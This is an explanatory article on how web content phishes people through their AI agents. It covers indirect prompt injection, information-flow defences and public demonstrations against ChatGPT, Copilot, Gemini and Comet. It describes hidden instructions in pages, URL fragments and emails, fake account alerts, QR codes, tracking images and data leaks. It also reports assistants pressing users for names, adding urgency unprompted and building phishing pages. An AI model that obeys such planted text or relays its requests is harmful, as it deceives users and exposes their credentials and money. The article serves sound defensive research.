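# How web pages can phish people through their own AI agents

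## How a request on a web page reaches the user through an agent

Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords, money or personal details by posing as somebody they trust. The message usually goes straight to the victim, most often by email, but it can also reach them through an AI agent. An agent is a language model that reads content and uses tools, such as a browser, on a user's behalf. Anyone who can put text on a page that the agent reads has some chance of influencing what the agent tells its user next, for example that it needs a password.

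Suppose a user asks a browser agent to compare a few coffee machines. The agent opens several shops and review sites. To steal the user's password, an attacker has put a false notice on one page that the session has expired and the visitor must sign in again to see prices. The agent stops and tells the user that it can finish the comparison once they sign in again. The user trusts the request because the agent has behaved sensibly for the past five minutes, and signs in.

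The agent read the page, which put the page's text in the model's context beside the user's instructions. The model then wrote a message that passed on the page's request, and the user acted on it. Nothing in the request showed that it came from the page. A request that the agent makes but that originates in untrusted content is called a relayed request.

### From the page to the user

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that perceives its environment, keeps state over many turns, carries out plans toward a goal, and changes its environment through tools or through messages to other agents. A browser agent does this in a loop, which *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes as a<sub>t</sub> = Π(s<sub>t</sub>, T, B, H<sub>t</sub>). The next action a<sub>t</sub> (a click,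 some typing, a move to another page) depends on the current view of the page s<sub>t</sub>, the task T, background information B about the user, and the history H<sub>t</sub> of earlier steps. The action changes the page, and the agent looks at it again before choosing another action. The user supplies T and B, while whoever controls the page supplies s<sub>t</sub>. The function Π takes all of these inputs together, and its output can be a question to the user as well as a click.

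Depending on the product, an agent reads the page's underlying code, a structured outline of its elements, a screenshot, or some mixture, so it may take in text that is invisible to a human visitor. The attacker does not have to own the site. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), written for Google's browser security team, lists malicious sites, third-party content in embedded frames, and user reviews as places where hostile text can appear. The false notice about the coffee machine could be in a customer review on an honest shop's page.

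The software then adds that text to the model's context, the single stretch of text from which the model predicts what comes next. The context already contains the developer's instructions and the user's request. If the model treats something from the page as an instruction, that is indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. The injection is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything to the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example without a browser, in which a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it.

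"Treats as an instruction" has to be read broadly, because the sign-in notice need not contain any command to the agent. It can be a false statement about the website, such as that the user's session has expired, and real shops often show the same notice when it is true. An agent that believes the false notice and passes it on is doing what a helpful assistant should do with a genuine one. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) notes that for filters that scan incoming text, detecting a well-developed attack becomes the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It also observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. So a model that ignored every embedded command might still relay a false request.

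The agent's message to the user can also make phishing harder to spot. A phishing email gives the reader some things to check, such as the sender's address, the spelling and the link. When an agent passes on a web page's request, the model writes in its own fluent style and fits the request to the user's task. Unless the design forces the model to name the page, the message may not mention it.

The user then types a password into the chat, signs in on a page that the agent has open, or presses a button to approve. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this pattern agent-mediated deception because an outsider manipulates the agent first and the person only through it. They contrast it with ordinary phishing, which starts with an unsolicited message from a stranger. A user who has delegated a task, by contrast, is mostly waiting for it to finish.

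### Why a model cannot dependably tell whose words it is reading

Language models have no guaranteed way to keep track of who wrote what, which would be the obvious remedy. Some older software has a similar safeguard. A database, for example, can accept a customer's name in a form that guarantees the engine will never execute it as a command, whatever characters it contains. David C explains that a language model makes no underlying distinction between data and instructions, and only predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) at each step.

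*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) traces the gap to the score a standard model uses to decide how much one token should draw on another. The score is a<sub>ij</sub> = h<sub>i</sub><sup>⊤</sup>h<sub>j</sub>/√d, where h<sub>i</sub> and h<sub>j</sub> are the vectors that represent the two tokens and d is the number of entries in each vector. It depends only on content and has no term for whether a token came from the user or from a stranger's web page.

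Developers wrap each part of the context in tags that identify its source, such as the user's message or the output of a tool, which is where web pages usually go. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep these sources distinct internally. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect. When a text's style and tag disagreed, the models went largely by the style. In one model, text that sounded like a user scored 99.7% as the user's under the user tag and 87.6% under the tool tag. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion about the text's source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

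Models do resist some of these attacks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that delimiters, role labels and warnings help but do not create a hard security boundary. Training helps much more than it used to. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08%, or fewer than one run in 1,250, for Claude Opus 4.8 in its browser agent, Claude in Chrome. This rate is the share of test runs that produced the outcome the testers had defined as a success for the attacker. The internal test combined techniques already known to be effective, but attackers adapt. Ye and colleagues point to earlier work in which human testers achieved success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Anthropic also tells users that the chance of an attack is still not zero.

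Probably no one can close the gap completely in models as they are now built. OpenAI has said that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that models cannot guarantee perfect prevention if they process trusted and untrusted text together with no enforced separation. Different architectures might escape that result. An experimental design by Zhang and colleagues attaches an origin label to every token and builds the label into the score above. In their tests on four datasets, injected instructions almost never took effect. But the design aims only to stop the model from treating outside text as instructions. The model can still use that text as information, which arguably includes a false notice that a session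 has expired.

### Why products ask the user, and why the question is worth attacking

Since vendors cannot promise that the model will resist malicious instructions, they require the user's approval for the actions that can do the most damage. This makes sense up to a point, because an agent in someone's own browser may have access to accounts they are signed in to, payments and sent messages are hard to undo, and the user knows best whether they meant to buy something.

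An approval request is a message or dialog in which the agent, or the software around it, asks the user to allow an action. Chrome's agent, as Parker describes it, asks before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it lets the browser sign in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before completing a purchase, sending a message or taking other consequential actions, so that the user can either give permission or do the step themselves. Parker calls these confirmations guardrails against both model mistakes and adversarial input. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar practice for purchases and emails. Claude in Chrome asks the user before sensitive actions, such as entering sensitive information into a page, and Anthropic bars it entirely from some actions, including purchases.

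If an agent could pay and log in by itself, an attacker would only need to mislead the model. When the agent has to ask first and the model has no direct access to saved passwords (as in Chrome), the attacker needs to mislead the user as well. The requirement to ask also makes a malicious request look routine, because users expect the agent to stop and ask about sign-ins and payments, and they have presumably approved many legitimate requests before the malicious one arrives. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" in its top ten for agents and describes it as confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions.

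Vendors' advice to users has the same problem. Anthropic tells them to stop the task immediately if Claude suddenly starts requesting sensitive information, since this could indicate a prompt injection attempt. This is good advice, but it depends almost entirely on the request seeming sudden, and a request to sign in halfway through a shopping task does not. OpenAI asks users to check carefully that an action looks right before they confirm it, but the user's idea of what the action is for may come from the agent's description.

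The problem also remains when an agent asks the user less often. In Anthropic's "Automatically approve" mode, Claude reviews each of its own actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. After a block, Anthropic says, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or pauses and asks the user. The user sees fewer questions, but some of them will come up when something on a page has set off the safety check.

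An attacker can also influence some questions more than others. Chrome checks a fixed list to decide whether to ask about a banking site, so no page can persuade the model to skip that question. But page text may have influenced every word the model writes in the chat.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Reports of "AI phishing" tend to run together three different outcomes of an injection.

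In one kind of attack, the agent sends the user's data to the attacker without anyone asking the user. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer overnight emails. One email tricks the agent into finding bank statements and sending them to the attacker. In *LoginTrap*, an agent that already has the user's details types them into a fake login page, which happened in 86% of test runs on average. Limiting the data an agent has and the places it can send that data helps prevent these attacks.

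In another, the agent shows the user a harmful link or a false warning, and the user follows it to a page that the attacker runs. The agent in effect advertises the page, and is more credible than an ordinary advertisement. From there it is fairly conventional phishing, in which the user can inspect the web address and the browser may recognize the site as a scam.

The remaining outcome is a relayed request, in which the agent passes on the page's request by asking the user for a password, a payment or an approval. The user may have only the agent's words to judge the request by, and those words arrive through the channel that the product set aside for oversight.

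These categories can overlap. A user who approves a request may be authorizing the agent to send the data, and a chatbot can ask for a password in one turn and offer a link in the next. The distinction still matters for interpreting the evidence. A test of whether agents leak data they already hold cannot show how often people would type in the same data when asked, because that also depends on the person.

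### The 2023 demonstrations

The idea is almost as old as chatbots that can read the web. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and at first mostly described users attacking a model through their own prompts. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues pointed out that the user might be the victim. Under fraud, their list of threats includes a model "directly asking users for their accounts' credentials".

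They tried a milder version on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. Users of Microsoft's Edge browser could open the chatbot in a sidebar and opt in to letting it read the open page. Greshake told Vice that Bing inserted some content from the current tab when a sidebar conversation began. The researchers opened a locally stored page in which they had hidden text telling the chatbot to learn the user's real name. One of them then played the user and asked about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, asked about plans for the day, and moved on to work. When the tester claimed to be a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had a name, it used the name to press the tester to follow a link. If a user declined to give a name, the chatbot could ask again later in the conversation. The hidden text didn't specify any persuasion techniques,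 so the model came up with its own.

In a second demonstration, the chatbot told the user that they had won a gift card and had to verify their account to claim it. It added, without being instructed to, that the offer would not last. The researchers noted that the user could then enter their credentials either in the chat or on a phishing page behind a link.

Greshake and colleagues showed that the route exists in a real product and takes an attacker very little effort, and they reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft. They gave no success rates, and the only users were the researchers themselves, who knew what was coming. They acknowledged that the chatbot sometimes pushed for information or clicks so blatantly that it might put people off. They conjectured that users might trust a search engine's output more than a phishing email, and left this to future studies with real users.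 Later sections cover the named demonstrations since 2025 and the experiments on whether people notice.

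## What information-flow theory says about asking the user

In the coffee-machine example, the user could not see that the sign-in request began on a web page. Information-flow control, a branch of computer security dating from the 1970s, addresses this problem. Software labels each piece of data when it arrives, carries the label through every computation, and checks it before any important action. Several research groups have recently applied the method to AI agents. The theory also explains exactly what an approval does and when it stops working as a safeguard.

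### Two labels and one rule

Labels can record secrecy (who may read the data) or integrity (who may have influenced it). A relayed request is mainly an integrity problem. The simplest scheme has two integrity labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The user's messages and the developer's instructions start as trusted, while anything an outsider could have written, such as a web page, starts as untrusted.

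When a program combines data, the result takes the least trusted label among its inputs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write this as ℓ<sub>z</sub> = ℓ<sub>x</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>y</sub>, where z is computed from x and y, and ⊔ picks the less trusted of the two labels. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, T ⊔ T = T but U ⊔ T = U, so a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted, however little it contributes.

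A language model's reply may depend on anything in its context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with a simple agent whose replies take the combined label of the whole conversation so far. The conversation begins as trusted (T). When the agent opens the first shop's page, the label drops to untrusted (U) and stays there, because combining U with either label gives U.

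After that, "Which color would you like?" and "Please sign in again to see prices" carry the same label, even if the first came from the user's own task and the second from an attacker's review. A browser agent reads pages in nearly every task, so a warning based on this label would be accurate but would appear on nearly every message, and the user would learn nothing from it.

Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, which looks for the earlier messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone. That might clear the question about color, but their own design doesn't use it.

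### Labeling each value separately

The finer alternative keeps page text out of the main model's context. It builds on the "dual LLM pattern", which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the task and calls tools but doesn't read untrusted text directly. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The software stores each untrusted value in a named variable with its own label and gives the planning model only the name. The planning model can then have the software put the variable's contents into an email without reading them itself.

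In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, the planning model writes a program for the task. An interpreter runs the program and tracks each value's label. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. A hostile page can change a value that the program handles, such as a price, but it can't add a step.

FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, is less restrictive. It hides a value only when showing it would lower the conversation's label. If the planner needs information about a hidden value, it can query the quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. An attacker can do little with a single yes or no, so a policy may let the planner act on it. The planner can also open the full text, but then the whole conversation becomes untrusted, as in the simple agent.

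One of their test runs shows how this changes the message to the user. The user asked the agent to look up reviews of a Paris hotel and book it if its rating was above 4. The quarantined model put a summary of the reviews in one variable and the answer to the rating question in another. The planner read only the answer, which was "true", and booked the hotel. It then wrote a reply with a gap for the summary. The software could therefore identify which part of the message came from the reviews, something it could not have done with a single label for the whole conversation.

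### The guarantees cover tool calls

FIDES checks its policies just before each tool call. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, though they note that a designer who disagrees could check replies too. In one of their tests, an injected instruction told the agent to recommend a particular place. The benchmark counts the attack as successful if the agent obeys, but Costa and colleagues do not, because the agent's actions stay the same and no private data leaks. They write, "We do not protect against such attacks". The reply does keep its untrusted label, and they suggest that an interface could display the label or block the text, but blocking all such text could make the agent much less useful.

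CaMeL's policies also apply to tool calls, according to Kolluri and colleagues. Garby, Gordon and Sands (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026) point out that CaMeL has no soundness proof comparable to FIDES's, which covers one fixed agent design. They also found flows that CaMeL's tracking misses. For example, if a program changes a variable only when a secret condition holds, CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the change happens. Otherwise the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. Garby and colleagues built their own agent on machine-checked proofs that track labels through every step of the program.

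A relayed request can reach the user without breaking any of these policies, because the agent only has to write a sentence. If a FIDES-style agent asks its quarantined model for the price of a coffee machine and accepts only a number, the false sign-in notice can't fit into the answer. If the agent asks for a summary of the page instead, the notice can end up in the summary and then in the reply. The user may then type in the password, even though every tool call passed its check. The label on the summary could support a warning, but the system has to be designed to show one.

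### Approval as endorsement

The strictest rule, called noninterference, forbids untrusted data from having any effect on trusted actions. Few useful systems satisfy it. For example, an agent violates it by paying the price listed on a shop's page. Practical systems therefore include a step, called endorsement, that deliberately turns untrusted data into trusted data. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it.

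In information-flow theory, a user who approves a request is endorsing it. If the request is for a payment, the software then treats the payment as the user's order, even though a web page may have shaped it. Prudentia, an agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can ask the user either to approve a single tool call or to endorse a piece of data, which the agent may then act on freely. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, endorsing the list once replaces ten approvals, but a mistaken endorsement lets through ten actions.

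*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) compares a real attacker A<sub>r</sub>, who can change any untrusted data in a program p, with a weaker imaginary attacker A<sub>i</sub>, who can only choose values that go into endorsements and read what the program deliberately releases. The paper proves that if p passes its label checks, then for every A<sub>r</sub> there is an A<sub>i</sub> such that ⟦p | A<sub>r</sub>⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A<sub>i</sub>⟧, which means that the program's trusted outputs and the information it leaks are the same in both cases. By analogy, if an agent tracked labels perfectly, an attacker could influence its trusted actions only through what the agent asks the user to endorse with a click.

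The same literature has conditions for doing this safely, and relayed requests can break them. One condition on releasing secrets, robust declassification, requires that an attacker who interferes with a program learn no more than one who only watches. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) gives the example of a service that withholds new data until an embargo ends. The service compares the embargo time with a request time that the requester supplies, so the requester can get the data early by giving a later time.

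A user's rule about passwords can fail in the same way. The user may enter a password only when the site needs it, but the page supplies the evidence of that need. If we treat the agent and the user together as the program, an attacker who adds a false notice that the site needs the password learns more than one who only watches, because the user would not have revealed the password without the notice.

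Transparent endorsement allows data to be endorsed only if whoever supplied it could also read it. Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate this with a sealed-bid auction in which Bob submits "Alice's bid plus one" without being able to see Alice's bid. If the auctioneer endorses that bid, Bob wins by the smallest possible margin. An agent could create a similar problem by adding details from the user's account to a page's request. The user might take those details as proof that the request is genuine, even though the page's author has never seen them.

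Transparent endorsement alone would let a plain sign-in notice through, because the notice contains nothing that its author can't read. Cecchetti and colleagues' rule for endorsement excludes it by also requiring pc ⊑ ℓ, where ℓ is the label that the data will receive, pc is the label of everything that led the program to this step, and ⊑ means "at least as trusted as". If a page led the agent to ask, pc is U, and endorsement would make the data T. U ⊑ T is false, so the rule doesn't let an untrusted party decide when an endorsement happens. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) has a similar rule for the release of secrets, under which an attacker may influence neither the timing nor the content.

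Prudentia meets part of this standard. Fixed label checks determine when a tool call needs approval, so text on a page can't persuade the agent to skip asking. But Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might manipulate the information in the approval prompt, and they leave the prompt's design to future work. They report that no attack succeeds in one of their two sets of tests, but this result partly depends on assuming that a human would review harmful calls and stop them. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), covered in a later section, assumes instead that the model's own summary of an action may be false.

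An endorsement is easier to defend when it follows a check the attacker can't influence. In the embargo example, Askarov and Myers would let the service accept the requester's time after confirming that it is in the past. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) has similar checks for agents. The agent can accept a value if the user wrote it in the task, if it is on a short list the planner made itself, or if it agrees with an approved outside source.

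People can make such checks too, by remembering a price or recognizing the name of a shop. But a user who has only the agent's description may be relying on information the attacker supplied, with nothing independent to check it against. The theory counts any such influence by the attacker as a failure. It can't predict how often people are fooled, which has to be measured in experiments.

### One purchase, field by field

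Suppose the user has given the agent their home address and now tells it, "Buy the Lento 4 if it costs less than €150, and send it to my home address." The agent finds the machine in a shop and asks for approval to pay.

| Field | Value in the request | Source | Label | What the user can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Lento 4 | User's instruction | Trusted | Their own words |
| Price | €129 | Product page | Untrusted | The €150 limit |
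| Payee | KM Retail | Checkout page | Untrusted | Nothing, unless they know the shop |
| Delivery address | Home address | User | Trusted | Their own address |

If the agent puts all four values into one sentence, the combination rule makes the whole sentence untrusted. That label doesn't show the user which values are their own (the item and address) and which came from the shop (the price and payee). Because the user recognizes their own two values, the whole request may look right to them.

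The label on the item covers only the name that the user typed. The page is still the only evidence that the shop's listing really is a Lento 4. The price is easier to check, because software can compare €129 with the user's limit before it asks the user anything. A dishonest page could still raise the price, but only to just under €150.

The payee is the hardest field. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay a bill. The document with the bill contains both the real account and an injected request to pay a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool and take their details from the same document, so a label that names only the document can't distinguish them.

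SIEVE, their defense, is more specific. Before the task starts, it ties each detail of an action to a value in the user's instruction, to a particular field in a tool's result, or, if neither is possible, to the result as a whole. The Lento 4 would be tied to the instruction, and the price could be tied to the price field of a product record. A payee that appears only in the running text of a page would be tied to the whole result. SIEVE sends such cases to a second check, partly run by a language model, which can approve the action, block it or ask the user. So the user may well have to judge the payee, the detail they know least about.

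A small change in the instruction can also make the item untrusted. If the user asks for the best-rated machine under €150, the choice depends on ratings from the page. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) describes an agent that has to order from the highest-rated restaurant. A restaurant with a rating of 3.9 claims a 4.9 in a field meant for its own description, and the agent picks it over one with a genuine 4.5. A safety check on the order then finds nothing wrong, because the order is consistent with the false rating. Browser tools can make this worse by merging articles, advertisements and user comments into a single stream of text. The agent then has to guess who wrote what, and labels for individual fields are only as accurate as the software's knowledge of who controls each part of the page.

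Whether the agent asks about the payee depends on the policy. Costa and colleagues describe a strict policy that requires the decision to pay and every detail of the payment to be trusted, so a payee from a web page would stop the purchase. But in their tests of sending money, they checked only the decision and ignored the labels on the details. Under that policy, an agent that decided to pay before reading the page could send money to a payee it had never seen, without asking the user.

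### What strict tracking costs

The main objection to these designs is that they block a lot of legitimate work. Costa and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated applications. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking them.

| Application | No policy checks | Checks, one label per conversation | Checks, FIDES |
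|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Separate labels recover much of the loss everywhere except in travel, where many tasks use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted conversation. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks but still only 56.2% of the banking tasks, compared with 96.2% for an agent without checks. Today's models would probably handle the variables better, but some banking tasks would still fail because they ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy is meant to prevent. CaMeL has a similar problem. Garby and colleagues found that turning on its policy checks halved the number of banking tasks completed.

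*APPA* (2026) makes the objection more generally. If labels can only fall, an agent that has read untrusted data is stuck for the rest of the task unless the system gives it an approved way to recover. Asking the user to approve every blocked action isn't a good solution, because people tire of approving things.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair because products without such tracking also stop to ask before consequential actions, and the benchmarks ignore those interruptions. When those interruptions are counted, tracking labels saves the user work. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks without asking anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, whose planner knows the policies in advance.

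Other designs accept weaker guarantees to complete more tasks. SIEVE finished 87.63% of AgentDojo tasks without an attack, and attackers achieved their goal in 0.34% of attacked runs. On a second benchmark, where the right action depends more on what the agent finds along the way, attackers succeeded in 5.94% of runs. A simulated user answered SIEVE's questions in these tests, so the figures don't include the mistakes that real people would make.

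Prudentia did best on a benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where it stopped every attack and never had to ask the user anything. The tasks there were to post a comment or upvote a post, and the agent could do both without reading what other users had written. But an agent can't buy a coffee machine without reading what the shop has written, because the price and the payee have to come from the shop. Better tracking can spare users questions about values they supplied themselves, but the remaining questions will mostly be about values that an attacker could have written.

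## Public demonstrations against deployed assistants

Security researchers have repeatedly made deployed assistants pass false requests to their users. Since the Bing Chat tests of 2023, they have done this with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and browsers built around an AI agent. The researchers write the hostile text, put it where the assistant will read it, and act as the victim themselves, so nobody loses money. They normally report the problem to the vendor before making it public.

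Many attacks on AI browsers, such as LoginTrap and BioShocking, work without asking the user anything. In BioShocking, six AI browser tools leaked data after researchers disguised the request as a game (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). Other demonstrations end with the assistant showing the user something false, and the user then has to decide how to respond.

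### A false account alert in ChatGPT

Permiso, an identity security company, tested ChatGPT's page summaries in spring 2026 and named the resulting attack ChatGPhish. Its researchers added hostile text to the README, or introductory page, of a software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. They then used a Firefox feature that sends the open page to ChatGPT and asks for a summary. To rule out GitHub as the cause, they repeated the test with an ordinary web page on their own server and got the same behavior.

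According to Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, ChatGPT first gave a genuine summary of the project, then a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account, with a link to click. The notice had the same formatting and tone as the rest of the reply, and nothing showed that it came from the page.

In a second version, the reply contained a QR code. A user who scans it continues on a phone, away from the desktop browser's protections, such as link previews, blocklists of known scam sites, and password managers that check the site's address. A third version did not ask the user to do anything. ChatGPT's interface loaded an image from the researchers' server, which recorded the user's IP address, browser type and the exact time. An attacker could use these details to confirm that a particular person had read the page through ChatGPT, and then follow up.

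Anyone who can edit a web page could make a fake warning about the user's ChatGPT account appear inside ChatGPT itself, where it would be more convincing than in an email from a stranger. The demonstration stopped at the link, though, and the chat did not include a request for a password. A user who clicked the link would have arrived at an ordinary website with a visible address. Some users would presumably also notice that an account alert is out of place under a summary of a software project.

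OpenAI takes such reports through Bugcrowd, a company that runs vulnerability programs for vendors. Permiso reported the problem on April 29, 2026, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce it. Permiso sent a fuller report on May 1, which the program first marked "Not Applicable" and later marked as a duplicate of an issue already on file. Permiso asked for further discussion of the phishing and the QR codes on May 7 and published its findings on May 29.

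Permiso's timeline includes no fix, and eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) inferred that OpenAI had not made one. That was a reasonable guess at the time, though a vendor can fix a flaw without telling the people who reported it. The "duplicate" label suggests that OpenAI already knew of something similar. It is unclear whether the attack still works.

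An optional ChatGPT setting would probably stop part of this attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a mode that, among other things, limits ChatGPT's live web access and the images in its replies. OpenAI announced it in February, before Permiso's report, and extended it to personal accounts in June. Without outside images, the QR code and the tracking should fail. A text-only false notice could still appear if the page's text reached the model by some means other than live web access.

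Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher behind the work, thinks the solution lies in the software that displays the assistant's reply, not in better models. In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, he argues that attackers need only one way past a model's defenses, so the software should track where each part of the reply came from. It should show links from a summarized page differently from the assistant's own links and not load outside images automatically. This applies the labeling idea from information-flow control to the screen instead of to tool calls. It would help with links and images, which the software can trace back to the page fairly easily, but sentences the model has rewritten are harder to trace.

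### The same trick in Copilot, and a different response

Permiso had already found a similar weakness in Microsoft's Copilot, where hostile text in an email led Copilot to include a believable security alert in its summary. In *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026), Ahmeti says the most interesting finding was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's interface. This is the researcher's impression of his own demonstration, and he cites no test with users.

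Microsoft gave the Copilot flaw a CVE number, the public identifier for a software vulnerability. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, credits Ahmeti and gives March 12, 2026 as the publication date. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists an official fix, no known exploitation, and a high severity score of 7.1 out of 10.

Microsoft may have taken seriously a different harm from the one OpenAI dismissed. Microsoft's entry describes a flaw that discloses information. The severity score rates damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and this flaw scored "high" for confidentiality but only "low" for integrity. None of the three measures how likely a person is to believe a false alert. A researcher who wants a high score therefore has a reason to emphasize the data leak over the deception.

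### HashJack: hostile text in the web address

The attacker's text doesn't have to be on the page. In the summer of 2025, Vitaly Simonovich of the network security company Cato Networks tested Perplexity's Comet, Copilot in Microsoft Edge and Gemini in Google Chrome. Comet could fill in forms and click buttons for the user, while the versions of Copilot and Gemini he tested mainly answered questions about the open page.

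In *HashJack*, Simonovich (2025) put hostile text after the # sign in a link. Browsers normally use that part of an address to jump to a place on a page and don't send it to the website, but the three assistants received the complete address. An attacker can therefore use a bank's real website without changing anything on it, and the bank's records would show an ordinary visit. The victim must still arrive through the attacker's link, which could be in an email, a social media post or another web page (Infosecurity Magazine, *HashJack Indirect Prompt Injection Weaponizes Websites*).

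Simonovich tried six scenarios on mock websites, two of which resemble the false sign-in notice in the coffee-machine example. In both, a user on a bank's site asked the assistant about new services and benefits. In the first, the answer included a security alert, a phone number and a link to a WhatsApp chat. This is callback phishing, in which the victim contacts the attacker. In the second, the answer included a notice to log in again before viewing the account, with a link to a page the attacker controlled.

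| | Comet | Copilot in Edge | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alert with phone number | Appeared | Appeared | Appeared |
| Login link | Appeared | Appeared, but a click opened a confirmation dialog | Often turned into a Google search link |
| First response | "Not Applicable" | Acknowledged the same day | Low severity, not a vulnerability |
| Later response | Critical severity | Confirmed the issue | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" |
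| Status on November 25, 2025 | Fixed | Fixed | Unresolved |

Edge and Chrome had some protection against the link but none against the phone number. A user can dial a number without clicking, so no dialog appears, and the rest of the fraud happens over the phone, which browsers can't monitor. Even in Edge, the dialog only helps users who have some reason to doubt the link, and the assistant has just given them a reason to click it.

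Perplexity's response changed most. Simonovich reported the problem on July 30, 2025, could not reach the company, and went through Bugcrowd, which closed the case on August 19 because it saw no security impact. He sent more scenarios two days later and Bugcrowd reopened the case, but nothing more happened until October 10, when Perplexity admitted that it had mishandled the report and rated the problem critical. It applied a final fix on November 18.

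Microsoft confirmed the issue within about three weeks of the report and said on October 27 that it had applied a fix and looked for similar variants. A Google engineer reproduced the behavior within two days, but the company did not consider it a vulnerability. Simonovich then filed a second report with Google's abuse team, which decided on October 3 that Gemini was working as intended.

Perplexity gave its highest rating to something that Google declined to fix, perhaps partly because the consequences differed. In another of the six scenarios, Comet sent the user's name, account number and other details to an outside server in the background while it answered a question about loans. Simonovich didn't see Copilot or Gemini do this. For Google, the remaining problem was that an assistant could display false text, with links that often led to a search page. However, the false phone number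 would have been just as dangerous in Chrome as in Comet.

The same prompts failed on Claude for Chrome and on Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Simonovich doesn't explain why. Those products may not have passed the end of the address to the model, or the models may have ignored it. A better-written prompt might have worked if the models ignored the text, but no wording could have worked by this route if they never received it.

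### A checkout page written by the assistant

Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly of Radware, another network security company, demonstrated an attack on Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT in which the assistant itself produced the phishing page. They reported it to both vendors in January 2026. The hostile text was in a shared file or in an email that the assistant read through a connected mailbox, not on a web page.

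In Radware's *The AI Is the Phisher*, the user asks for the cheapest wireless headphones on Amazon. The assistant replies that the answer is ready and gives a link, which downloads a file. When the user opens the file, the browser shows what looks like an Amazon shopping and checkout page. The page asks for an email address, password, shipping address and card details, and sends them to the researchers' server when the user submits the form.

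The attacker chose in advance which details to ask for, but the model designed the page around what the user wanted. Babo and Nakibly write that a banking question could have produced a banking page. Ordinary phishers have to guess which bank or shop a victim uses, and most of their messages go to people who don't use it.

The victim still has to click the link, open the downloaded file, type in the details and submit them. The browser would also show the location of a file on the user's own computer instead of Amazon's address. A careful user has a fair chance of stopping before submitting anything, but Radware didn't test how many would.

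The researchers also showed a variant in which the user types nothing. The assistant collected facts it already had about the user, such as a home address and daily routine, and put them in the file, which sent them off as soon as the user opened it. The leak still requires one click, but the user never knowingly supplies any information.

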